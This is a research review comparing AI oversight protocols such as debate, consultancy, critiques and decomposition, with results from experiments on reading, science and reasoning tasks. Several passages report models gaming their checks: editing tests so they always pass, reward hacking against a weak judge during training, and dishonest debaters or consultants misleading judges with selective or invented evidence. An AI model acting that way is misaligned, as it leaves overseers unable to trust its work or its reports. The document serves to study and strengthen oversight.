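# Comparing AI oversight protocols on the same tasks, judges and measures

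## What are oversight protocols, and what does it take to compare them?

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure that determines what a judge sees and asks before ruling on a stronger AI model's answer. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. Research on these protocols is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. Researchers have proposed many protocols since 2018, and a smaller set of experiments runs several of them on the same questions, with the same judge, to find which helps the judge most.

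A judge who couldn't have solved a problem can't check an answer by working it out themselves, so they have to go by whether it looks right. A model that learns from that judge's approval may learn only to give answers that look right. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) raise this worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training models on people's ratings of their outputs. Their concern is that if the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the training rewards answers for sounding truthful.

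*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out an entire social science research project. The agent has to make dozens of choices with more than one defensible option and follow unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would find it very hard to judge the finished output directly. Mistakes in supervision matter because AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments for programming often find cheats, such as editing the tests so that they always pass.

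### One question under five protocols

Suppose a town publishes a forty-page report on its ferry, and the yes-or-no question is whether the ferry carried more passengers in 2024 than in 2023. The correct answer is no, although the summary table suggests yes, giving 48,000 passengers for 2023 and 52,000 for 2024. According to a footnote near the end, the operator began counting each return ticket as two passengers instead of one in July 2024. It sold 6,000 return tickets from then until the end of the year, so the 2024 total is 46,000 under the old method. The strong model has read the whole report, but the judge has not.

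Under direct questioning, the judge reads the question and the two options without help, then returns a choice or a probability for each option. Without the report, its choice is close to a random guess. Direct questioning has no particular inventor, and researchers use it as a baseline. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) do so in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, reasoning that a protocol with a stronger model should do better than the weaker judge alone.

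In consultancy, one strong model, the consultant, argues for an answer, and the judge can question it. Michael and colleagues introduced this as a baseline for debate, with human experts standing in for future AI systems. They assigned the consultant its answer, which was right half the time. In a later "open" version, the consultant chooses its answer. Suppose the experimenters assign yes. The consultant quotes the two totals accurately from the table, and the judge asks whether anything changed between the years. The consultant replies that the same boats ran on the same route, which is true. The judge answers yes, which is wrong. If the experimenters had assigned no, the consultant would have quoted the footnote and the judge would probably have answered correctly.

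Debate puts two strong models on opposite sides. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a zero-sum game in which both models see the question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then the judge decides who won. In the ferry debate, the first model quotes the totals and the second quotes the footnote. The first objects that the new counting rule covered only half a year, and the second replies by citing the 6,000 tickets. The judge reads the exchange, does one subtraction and answers no.

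Debate is designed to let the judge decide without reading the forty pages. Irving and colleagues describe the full case for an answer as a tree of points and counterpoints, too large to show to a person, and argue that two strong opponents will pick out the single branch that decides the matter. This depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though they call it an empirical question whether that holds in any given setting. If the second model had missed the footnote, the judge would have had two speeches to read and no better grounds for a decision than before. Later experiments often use a variant called proposer-critic debate, in which one model proposes and defends an answer and a second argues about whether it is correct, so neither has to defend a rival answer.

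A critique is a written assessment of the flaws in a proposed answer. Using AI to help human evaluators is an older idea, but in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to write critiques, mostly of summaries, and gave them to the people checking those summaries. In the ferry example, the judge reads the question, the proposed answer ("yes, 52,000 against 48,000") and one comment, which says that the 2024 total counts return tickets sold after June twice. The model that proposed the answer gets no reply. The judge then rules the answer right or wrong. Here it rules the answer wrong, which amounts to "no" because there are only two options. The judge still has to decide whether the criticism holds, since a critique doesn't always mean the answer is flawed. Saunders and colleagues had their models produce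 one even when the answer was perfect.

Decomposition splits the question into smaller ones that the judge or a weaker model can answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) traces one version, "factored cognition", to 2018 work by the research organisation Ought, in which a person breaks a hard task into manageable subtasks. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a person picks useful subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined result by itself. The ferry question might split into four: what the total was for 2023, what it was for 2024, whether the counting method changed, and how many tickets the change affected. The judge reads the short answers, subtracts 6,000 from 52,000 and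 returns no.

The verdict there depends on somebody thinking to ask the third question. If nobody does, every other answer can be correct and the verdict still wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) also points out that splitting a problem helps only as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, and that some subtasks of a hard research problem will remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Looking up a ferry total is easier to judge than the whole problem, but how far the subtasks of real research meet that condition is an open question.

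### Known answers and an artificial gap

To tell which protocol led judges to the truth, an experimenter needs the correct answers, which people using a protocol on a real question wouldn't have. Experiments therefore use questions with known answers and hide those answers from the judge until it has ruled.

This design is based on sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task at which a model is better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts work with the model without help from experts, who only grade the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues hope this will lead to techniques that work on the first attempt, before any expert has checked the result. In their own experiment, they simplified the design and replaced the expert graders with multiple-choice datasets whose answers were already known. Most later comparisons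 do the same. Their usual measure is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's verdict matches the known correct answer. With two options in random order, guessing gives 50% accuracy on average.

The experimenter also has to create a gap between the judge and the strong model. In the ferry example it is an information gap, because the model can see material that the judge cannot. This kind of gap is easy to create and control. Michael and colleagues created theirs with science fiction stories that averaged about 27,700 characters. The debaters had the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. The plots were invented, so outside knowledge didn't help. In 91% of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

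In a capability gap, by contrast, the judge and the strong model see the same material, but the strong model reasons better or knows more. The ferry example would have a capability gap if the judge had all forty pages but tended to stop reading at the summary table. Kenton and colleagues included both kinds of gap in their 2024 comparison. On some tasks, only the debaters had the source article. On others, there was no article, and the judge was simply a weaker model than the debaters.

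Whether an experiment uses a gap in information or a gap in ability affects how useful its result is. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that hiding information is a poor proxy for a difference in ability. A person can often spot a contradiction between two speakers without having read the source, but a lie that is beyond the judge's ability to reason through can deceive even a judge who knows the subject. The argument seems right, since the systems that oversight is meant for will not usually owe their advantage to a hidden document. But information gaps do occur in practice, such as when a person asks a model about a contract too long to read.

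Capability gaps are harder to create and measure. Jiang and colleagues define theirs by baseline accuracy. The judge, answering alone, must score lower than at least one of the two strong models, or lower than both in the stricter version. Gaps measured this way vary widely. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired Gemini 3.1 Pro with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash as judge on a set of abstract grid puzzles. On their own, Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles and Flash solved 12.5%. In one of their pairs for programming problems, the stronger model solved 73.7% alone and the judge solved 65.2%. Both judges count as weaker, but the second could have solved most of the problems without help.

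When people are the judges, the gap can disappear. Bowman and colleagues recruited two groups of five, and in each group one person working alone beat the model and far outscored the other four. On exam questions, for example, the score was 84% against 57%. The researchers left these two people out of the results because such participants have little to gain from the model's knowledge.

### What has to stay the same

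A comparison of protocols is meaningful only if nothing but the protocol changes. At a minimum, this requires using the same tasks, judge, strong model, budget and scoring method.

Tasks can differ even when studies use the same dataset. Michael and colleagues took reading questions with four options and paired the correct one with the wrong option that earlier annotators had most often marked as the best distractor. Kenton and colleagues drew on the same collection but generally picked a wrong option at random, which should make the choice easier. Studies can also differ in which questions they select. Jiang and colleagues concentrate on questions where the two strong models disagree and at least one of them is right, so accuracy on their set is not comparable to accuracy on a random sample.

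The judge and the strong model have to stay the same across protocols because changing either one can change the result. A judge who is a better reader might find the ferry footnote under all five procedures, and a strong model that debates carelessly might miss it in every debate.

Budget is easier to overlook. The judge sees two speeches in each round of debate but only one in consultancy, so debate could win just because it shows the judge more of the source. Michael and colleagues therefore doubled the consultant's limits, from 750 to 1,500 characters a turn and from 250 to 500 characters of quotation. This evens out the text per round, but not everything else a protocol uses, such as computing time and the judge's patience.

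The score needs to be chosen with the same care, because judge accuracy can reward a judge for doing nothing. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a protocol in which the strong model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models are right so often on many tasks that this would beat any real protocol with a weak judge, even though it provides no oversight. Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much more credit a model earns from the judge by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. Elasky and colleagues still score the judge's verdicts, but they give equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge gains little by approving everything.

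### Answering a question or training a model

A protocol can do two jobs. One is at test time, when it helps someone using a finished model decide whether to accept an answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study this case in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* and count two kinds of failure, accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one. The town council with its ferry question is also an example of this case, since it wants one right answer today.

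In training, the judge's verdict becomes a reward, and the model changes to earn more of it. Irving and colleagues meant debate for this purpose. They note that after training, the model can just state its answer without a debate. For this use, the verdicts need to stay reliable as the model adapts to them over many steps. An occasional blind spot in the judge gives the council one wrong answer, but a model in training can find the blind spot and exploit it on every question, which is a form of reward hacking.

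Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems, using a smaller, fixed judge to provide the reward. They used the answer key only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run where it provided the reward. When the judge saw only the model's solution, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. The model started out slightly less accurate than its judge and overtook it after a little training, so the capability gap between them changed during training.

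The best protocol for use at test time may therefore not be the best for training. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals from a debate at test time made no measurable difference to the judge, but they left open whether rebuttals help in training. In the 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge led to faster reward hacking, and that an extra round of debate, a rebuttal to the critic, could make up for it. The tasks and models differ, so these results only suggest that rebuttals matter more in training. That possibility affects how to interpret experiments that don't train models to win debates. Kenton and colleagues present their 2024 results as a proxy for a protocol's worth in training, which is valid only if models merely instructed to argue behave much like models that have learned what persuades the judge.

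## What did the first comparisons find when the judge could not see the source?

Between 2022 and 2024, four experiments tested debate with an information gap on the same collection of stories. In the two from 2022, debate gave judges no measurable help. By 2024, it was making both human and model judges more accurate. The experimental designs had changed a lot, so the later results don't simply overturn the earlier ones.

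The stories come from a multiple-choice reading test that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) introduced in *QuALITY*. Its passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the question writers read each passage in full first. Annotators under a tight time limit could answer only half of the questions, while the human benchmark was 93.5%. Experimenters mostly pick the harder questions and the science fiction stories.

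In the full version of the design, two debaters who have read the story argue before a judge who never sees it, one for the correct option and the other for a wrong one. Debaters can support their claims with quotations. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) built a tool that marks a quotation as verified if its words exactly match the text, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and as unverified otherwise. They told judges to trust only verified quotations. Without such a check, they point out, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right, and the judge couldn't find out. The tool checks only the wording, so a debater can still quote a passage accurately and leave out a following paragraph that changes its meaning.

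### Two null results in 2022

The first two experiments let judges see at least part of the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers. Each argued for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters and picked one to three excerpts from the story as support. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to argue for. The judges, 194 online crowdworkers, had 90 seconds per question with the full story on the screen. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with the excerpts, or with both the excerpts and the arguments.

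Judges were more accurate when they had the excerpts, but adding arguments did not help. In about half of the questions, the wrong option had fooled hurried readers and careful readers had judged it the best distractor. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. They also did best with excerpts and no arguments on the remaining questions. Of 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

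The writers in that experiment never answered each other, which takes away much of the point of a debate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also recruited a new group of judges, kept the better half after a pilot (16 people), and gave them up to five minutes per judgment.

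One of their questions asks what an alien ship's main concern is. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong option is that it wants to deliver them to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer with the wrong answer added that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

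Judges who had the story and excerpts, but no arguments, were right 74.8% of the time. Judges who also read the arguments were right 72.8% of the time after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure. More judges abstained, and those without arguments were right 66.7% of the time, compared with 64.7% for those who had read the arguments and rebuttals. The arguments had no statistically significant effect under either set of bonuses.

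Bad writing doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals, and the averages were above 7 out of 10. They also found that 90% of the rebuttals on the correct side, and 85% on the wrong side, clearly responded to the argument they were meant to answer. They thought the questions were a more likely cause. Some asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both options were to some extent defensible.

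### Human debaters against GPT-4 in 2023

Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judges. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from the debating team at New York University, served as both debaters and judges. They completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023. Judges could question the debaters and decided when to stop. The researchers scored each verdict as log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. This score rewards judges for reporting their real confidence and penalizes them for prolonging the session.

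Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and 74% of the 96 consultancies with a human consultant. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed less of the story (3.5% compared with 5.8%). Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts on consultancies, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant that an opposing debater would have had every reason to supply.

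The ten-point gain is only narrowly significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison was not fully controlled. The researchers developed consultancy in June, four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of participants changed over that period. When they adjusted for differences between judges, the gain remained barely significant (p = 0.0487).

Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. Part of the reason is that GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it did so, compared with 74% when it defended the correct answer. It also debated poorly. About 35% of the material it quoted in debates had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% for people, and judges gave it low marks for engaging with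 its opponent. The researchers acknowledged that better prompts might have improved its performance.

### Model debaters help in 2024

Khan and colleagues did find a gain with models as debaters. In their main test, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo debated for three rounds. At each turn the model wrote 16 candidate arguments, and another copy, standing in for the judge, picked the most convincing one. The researchers also used this selection step to make some debaters more persuasive than others. Like Michael and colleagues, they let the consultant write twice as much as each debater, 300 words per argument instead of 150.

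The study recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts, so that the correct answers did not affect the selection. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The accuracies below include direct questioning as a baseline.

| Judge | Direct questioning | Assigned consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
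| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

The last figure for people comes from the original QuALITY annotators, who worked on a broader set of hard questions, so the ceiling for these 47 is probably higher. The researchers also measured direct questioning of people on a separate batch of 24 questions. Even allowing for that, debate's gain over direct questioning was large, at 28 points for both kinds of judge. The comparison with direct questioning matters because assigned consultancy is a weak baseline. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate again beat consultancy with every model judge the researchers tried.

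Debate also gave people a better sense of when to trust their own verdicts. Judges who read debate transcripts were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

### Which design changes could explain the early null results?

The experiments differ in at least five ways.

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
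|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who argues | Hired writers | Hired writers | People, mostly experienced debaters, or GPT-4 | Language models |
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Exchange | One argument each | Arguments and rebuttals | Until the judge stops | Three rounds |
| Can the judge ask questions? | No | No | Yes | In some conditions |
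| Debate compared with | Story and excerpts without arguments | Story and excerpts without arguments | Assigned consultancy | Assigned consultancy and direct questioning |

Time pressure probably does not explain why the arguments failed to help. In a pilot for the one-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference in accuracy. The judges in the two-turn experiment had up to five minutes and still gained nothing from the arguments.

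The length of the exchange doesn't explain much either. Adding rebuttals made no difference in 2022. Khan and colleagues later ran debates of up to six rounds, and their model judges did best after one or two. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges of models trained to debate were equally accurate after one turn and after two.

Michael and colleagues suggested that debaters have less reason to lie when a debate can always go another round, because they have to expect the opponent to expose any lie. They didn't test this separately. But Khan and colleagues got their gain with a fixed three rounds, so an open-ended debate can't be essential. Questions from the judge can't be essential either, since human judges in the 2024 experiment were just as accurate when they only read the transcript.

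Debaters' skill matters when the judge cannot see the story, since human judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with weaker models. Lack of skill is a less likely explanation for the 2022 results, because the writers were paid professionals whose arguments got good ratings. It also may not fully explain why debate with GPT-4 only tied with consultancy in 2023. In their first trial with human judges, Khan and colleagues used the same long-context version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues, without selecting the best of several arguments, and debate still beat consultancy. The two teams wrote their own prompts and set different length limits, and Michael and colleagues had fewer than 90 sessions in each GPT-4 condition. Prompts or chance could explain the tie just as well as a lack of ability.

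The judge's access to the text is the most plausible remaining explanation. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the debaters, and so pay little attention to them. None of the four experiments tested this by running the same debates with and without letting the judge see the story, so the support for it comes mostly from ruling out the alternatives.

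The comparison groups also differed in what the judges could see. In 2022, judges in the comparison group already had the story and a set of well-chosen excerpts, so the experiments measured only what arguments add to good evidence. In 2024, judges under direct questioning had neither, so the measured benefit of debate included the evidence it provided as well as the arguments. Both results can be true, because debate may greatly help a judge who has no evidence but add almost nothing when the judge already has it.

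### Does the debate find evidence or help the judge reason?

If so, the gains on QuALITY may show only that debate is a good way to retrieve the right passage from a long text. *L-Eval*, a benchmark for models that read long documents, includes 202 of the QuALITY questions. *L-Eval* (2023) found that most of them could be solved by extracting paragraphs. For example, one question asks why a character called Syme accepted a mission, and the answer is that he expected to collect a reward along the way. The relevant lines are quick to understand but take time to find in a long story, which fits the finding that hurried readers do badly. Michael and colleagues tried to limit the problem by leaving out questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, but answering a question that needs three or four sentences may still be mostly a matter of finding them.

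Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations contributed by comparing debates with quotations only, arguments only, and both. Model judges did worst with arguments alone, better with both, and best with quotations alone, because any free text gave the side with the wrong answer more room to mislead. The order was the same in consultancy. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiment because that format is more natural for people to read.

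Their human judges seem to have used debates in much the same way. Of the 16 who filled in a feedback form, 81% said they mostly relied on quotations. When the judges reached the wrong verdict in a debate, the most common cause, present in 67% of the errors, was that the debater with the correct answer had chosen its evidence badly. This agrees with the one-turn experiment of 2022, in which excerpts helped judges but arguments did not.

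Even on this reading, the rivalry between debaters helps the judge somewhat. The human consultants of 2023 quoted more of the story than the debaters did, yet their judges were wrong more often. A judge needs to see the passages that count against an answer as well as those that support it, and only an opponent has a motive to quote the opposing ones. The quotations-only debates of 2024 kept this rivalry, since each side still chose the lines that suited its own answer.

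A protocol that helps a judge find evidence may not help when the judge is less capable than the AI it oversees. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and recommend hidden text as a testbed partly because their own earlier trials without it had shown no such benefit.

### A judge that cannot see the image

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) kept the information gap but removed the verified quotations. Models with vision debated questions about an image before a judge that could read only text. An image has no sentences to quote, so the judge had to rely on each debater's description of it. The judge could check whether a debater's arguments were consistent with that debater's own description, but not whether the description matched the image.

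The debaters were four open models of about 7 billion parameters each, and the judge was a text-only model with 32 billion. The questions came from three benchmarks: MME (yes-or-no questions about perception and cognition), MathVista (mathematics with figures) and MMMU (college-level problems). The researchers ran each pair of models only on questions where the two gave different answers. Each model defended its own answer, so the consultancy was open consultancy. Debate and consultancy both lasted two rounds.

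Debate improved on consultancy more when the model was weaker. The weakest of the four, Molmo-O, was right on 30.7% of its disputed questions when it answered alone. The judge was right on 46.5% after consultancy with Molmo-O and on 59.3% after debates involving it. For the strongest, Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 55.0%, 59.9% and 60.5%, so the judge was barely more accurate after debate than after consultancy. In consultancy, the judge tended to believe whatever it was told, and the weaker models persuaded it far more often than they were right. In debate, a second model with a different answer gave the judge a reason to doubt the first.

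However, some of debate's advantage may have little to do with argument. The judge received two descriptions of the image in a debate but only one in consultancy. The judge was also much larger than the debaters and trained for reasoning, so on a mathematics problem it may have worked out the answer from the descriptions. Adhikari and Lapata report no condition in which the judge had both descriptions but no arguments, a comparison that Parrish and colleagues made with excerpts in 2022. Adhikari and Lapata also note that results got worse under both protocols when one model in a pair was far more accurate than the other, as with Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL on the yes-or-no questions.

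The researchers then used the judge's written reasoning as training material, without any correct answers from people. They trained LLaVA-1.5, an older vision model that had taken no part in the debates, and tested it each time on a benchmark left out of its training. Its average accuracy on the three benchmarks rose from 45.3% to 52.1% when it trained on reasoning from debates, but fell to 43.4% when it trained on reasoning from consultancies. The same large judge wrote both sets, so copying a bigger model can't by itself explain the improvement.

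## Does debate still win when the judge sees the whole problem?

When the judge can see everything the debaters see, debate loses most of its advantage over direct questioning. It still tends to beat assigned consultancy, which is a weaker baseline.

The best evidence comes from a 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, who ran the same protocols on tasks where an article was hidden from the judge and on tasks where nothing was hidden. Earlier research with model debaters had relied mainly on the QuALITY stories. Khan and colleagues ran trials without hidden text, but they used the same model for judges and debaters, so there was no capability gap between them.

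### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues built nine tasks from existing datasets and sampled 128 two-option questions for each. They used one dataset, GPQA, for two of the tasks.

| Group | Dataset | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden article | QuALITY | Long science fiction stories |
| Hidden article | BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles |
| Hidden article | GPQA with explanations | Very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation of the answer as the article |
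| Text, nothing hidden | GPQA | Very hard science questions without the explanation |
| Text, nothing hidden | MMLU | School and college questions on many subjects |
| Text, nothing hidden | GSM8K | Which of two short programs solves a grade-school mathematics problem |
| Text, nothing hidden | PrOntoQA | Which of two chains of logical steps is valid |
| Text, nothing hidden | TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods |
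| Images, nothing hidden | MMMU | College-level questions with pictures or diagrams |

PrOntoQA is the clearest example of a capability gap here. The judge reads a list of premises, such as "Fae is a cat", and has to decide whether a conclusion about Fae follows. The researchers made the wrong option by swapping "is" with "is not" in the correct chain of reasoning. The judge has every premise, so it can only go wrong by reasoning badly. On QuALITY, even a perfect reasoner could go wrong because the judge can't see the story.

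Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, was both debater and consultant in the main experiment. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemma was the weakest judge, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were about equally good. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it was the only judge on MMMU.

Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds. Debaters wrote at the same time as each other, while consultants took questions from the judge. For each turn, Gemini 1.5 Pro produced four drafts and picked the most persuasive. The researchers ran every consultancy twice, once for each answer. They asked debaters and consultants to stay within 150 words per turn, so the judge received twice as much argument per round in a debate, which may have given debate some advantage. When the article was hidden from the judge, a tool checked the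 wording of quotations, as in the earlier QuALITY experiments.

On the tasks with an article, direct questioning had two versions, one where the judge answered without the article and one where it read the whole article first. The second shows how much a judge loses by hearing arguments about a text instead of reading it.

### Which protocol won?

The table gives the results for each group of tasks. "No clear difference" means the gap between two protocols was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

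| What the judge couldn't see in the debate | Judge | Debate or assigned consultancy | Debate or direct questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate | Debate, if the judge answering alone had no article |
| Article | Gemma 7B | Debate | No gain from debate, if the judge answering alone had no article |
| Article | All four | – | Direct questioning, if the judge answering alone had the article |
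| Nothing (text tasks) | Gemma 7B | Debate | Direct questioning |
| Nothing (text tasks) | GPT-3.5 | Debate | Debate, by a small margin (p = 0.037) |
| Nothing (text tasks) | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Nothing (text tasks) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Debate | Direct questioning |
| Nothing (image task) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Debate, but significance is unclear | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

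The QuALITY result therefore also holds for two more sets of hidden articles and a different family of debaters. But all four judges did best when they read the article themselves. Even Gemma 7B did better with the full text than with a debate between two copies of a much stronger model. So if the judge can read the document, it is better to provide it than to hold a debate. Debate is useful when the document is too long for the judge or the judge isn't allowed to see it.

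On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues give little weight to two of the four judges. They think Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from any protocol. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters, so its result is little evidence about overseeing a stronger model. Of the other two judges, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.

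The evidence for a gain with GPT-3.5 is also weak. If debate made no difference to any of the four judges, four independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant result almost 19% of the time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a later Google DeepMind document, doesn't mention the GPT-3.5 exception. It summarises the finding as no significant advantage for debate over asking the weak judge directly when nothing is hidden, which seems a fair reading.

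The image task adds little evidence. The main text of the 2024 study describes consultancy as significantly worse than debate on MMMU, but an appendix does not report the difference as significant. MMMU was the only image dataset, and with 128 questions and an accuracy of around 70%, the margin of error is about plus or minus eight percentage points.

In a variant where the strong model chose its own answer, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice with debate than with consultancy, but slightly worse at accepting a right one. This affects the choice of baseline but not the comparison with direct questioning.

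### The same result with other models

A separate team ran debates on GSM8K alone. They generated wrong answers with worked solutions for 100 problems and paired each with the correct answer. Seven models took turns as debaters, each making a single argument, and four models judged them: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Debate was slightly better than consultancy but did not consistently beat direct questioning. With only 100 problems, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points. Still, none of the debaters or judges was a Gemini model, so the weak result for debate on reasoning tasks is not limited to Google's models.

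Khan and colleagues had found that when judges could not see the story, they became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. The team found no such relationship on GSM8K. More capable models were not consistently more persuasive either. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last of the seven debaters, and GPT-4o as judge ranked the older GPT-3.5 Turbo first. Judges also tended to favour models similar to themselves. Llama 2 7B, for example, sided most often with Llama 2 13B, a larger version of the same model. If a judge goes partly by familiar style, a debater can win more often without giving the judge better reasons to believe it.

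### Can a judge do worse after checking a few facts?

A judge may also have partial access to the source. In 2026, a researcher tested this with page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. One question was whether a trade blockade had strengthened or weakened one country compared with its neighbour. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could both read the description, debated for three rounds. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

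The judge saw only the debate, but it could ask a limited number of questions to an "oracle", another copy of the 70B model with access to the description. The judge could ask whether the description supported a particular claim from the debate, and the oracle answered yes, no or "not addressed". The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
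|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

Both judges made more mistakes with one to five checks than with none. Most of these figures come from 318 debates, three for each question, but the last figure comes from only 39. Some differences, such as the rise from 18.6% to 21.4%, are small enough to be chance, but the larger judge's rise from 1.9% to about 9% is less likely to be.

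The researcher then read the debates that judges had got right without checks but wrong with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's new errors, the judge had checked a true or roughly true claim by the honest debater and the oracle had called it false. For example, one judge asked if the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed, so the correct answer was "not addressed". The oracle answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable. In about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors, the judge had checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, and then treated the confirmation as a reason to believe the whole argument.

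A better oracle would fix the first problem but not the second, which comes from the judge's choice of what to check. In the ferry example, a judge with one check might ask whether the 2024 total was 52,000. The answer would be yes, and the judge would become more confident in the wrong verdict.

The experiment is weaker evidence about debate itself, because it had no direct questioning baseline. The 70B judge was right in 98% of debates without access to the text or verified quotations, which is suspiciously high. The wording of the options may have helped. In the blockade question, the correct answer included specific figures, such as a 60% loss of toll revenue, while the wrong one had none. The dishonest debater in that example also conceded its opponent's main fact about iron production. A judge could do well on such questions without much help from the debate.

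### Why hidden information makes such a difference

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) offers a mathematical account of when debate can help. Let X₀ be everything the judge has before the debate, and let m_A and m_B be the messages from the two debaters. The judge weighs the evidence for one answer against the other by adding up three terms:

Λ = Λ₀(X₀) + l_A(m_A; X₀) + l_B(m_B; X₀)

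Each term is a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence would be if the first answer were true than if the second were. A positive total favours the first answer, and a negative total the second. In the ferry example, the total for a judge without the report starts near zero. The passenger totals raise it, favouring yes, and the footnote then lowers it below zero, favouring no.

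Debate can then help only if the messages carry information about the correct answer that X₀ doesn't already contain. If Y is the correct answer and M is all the messages, this means I(Y; M | X₀) > 0, where I is mutual information, the amount one variable reveals about another. A quotation from a hidden story easily meets this condition.

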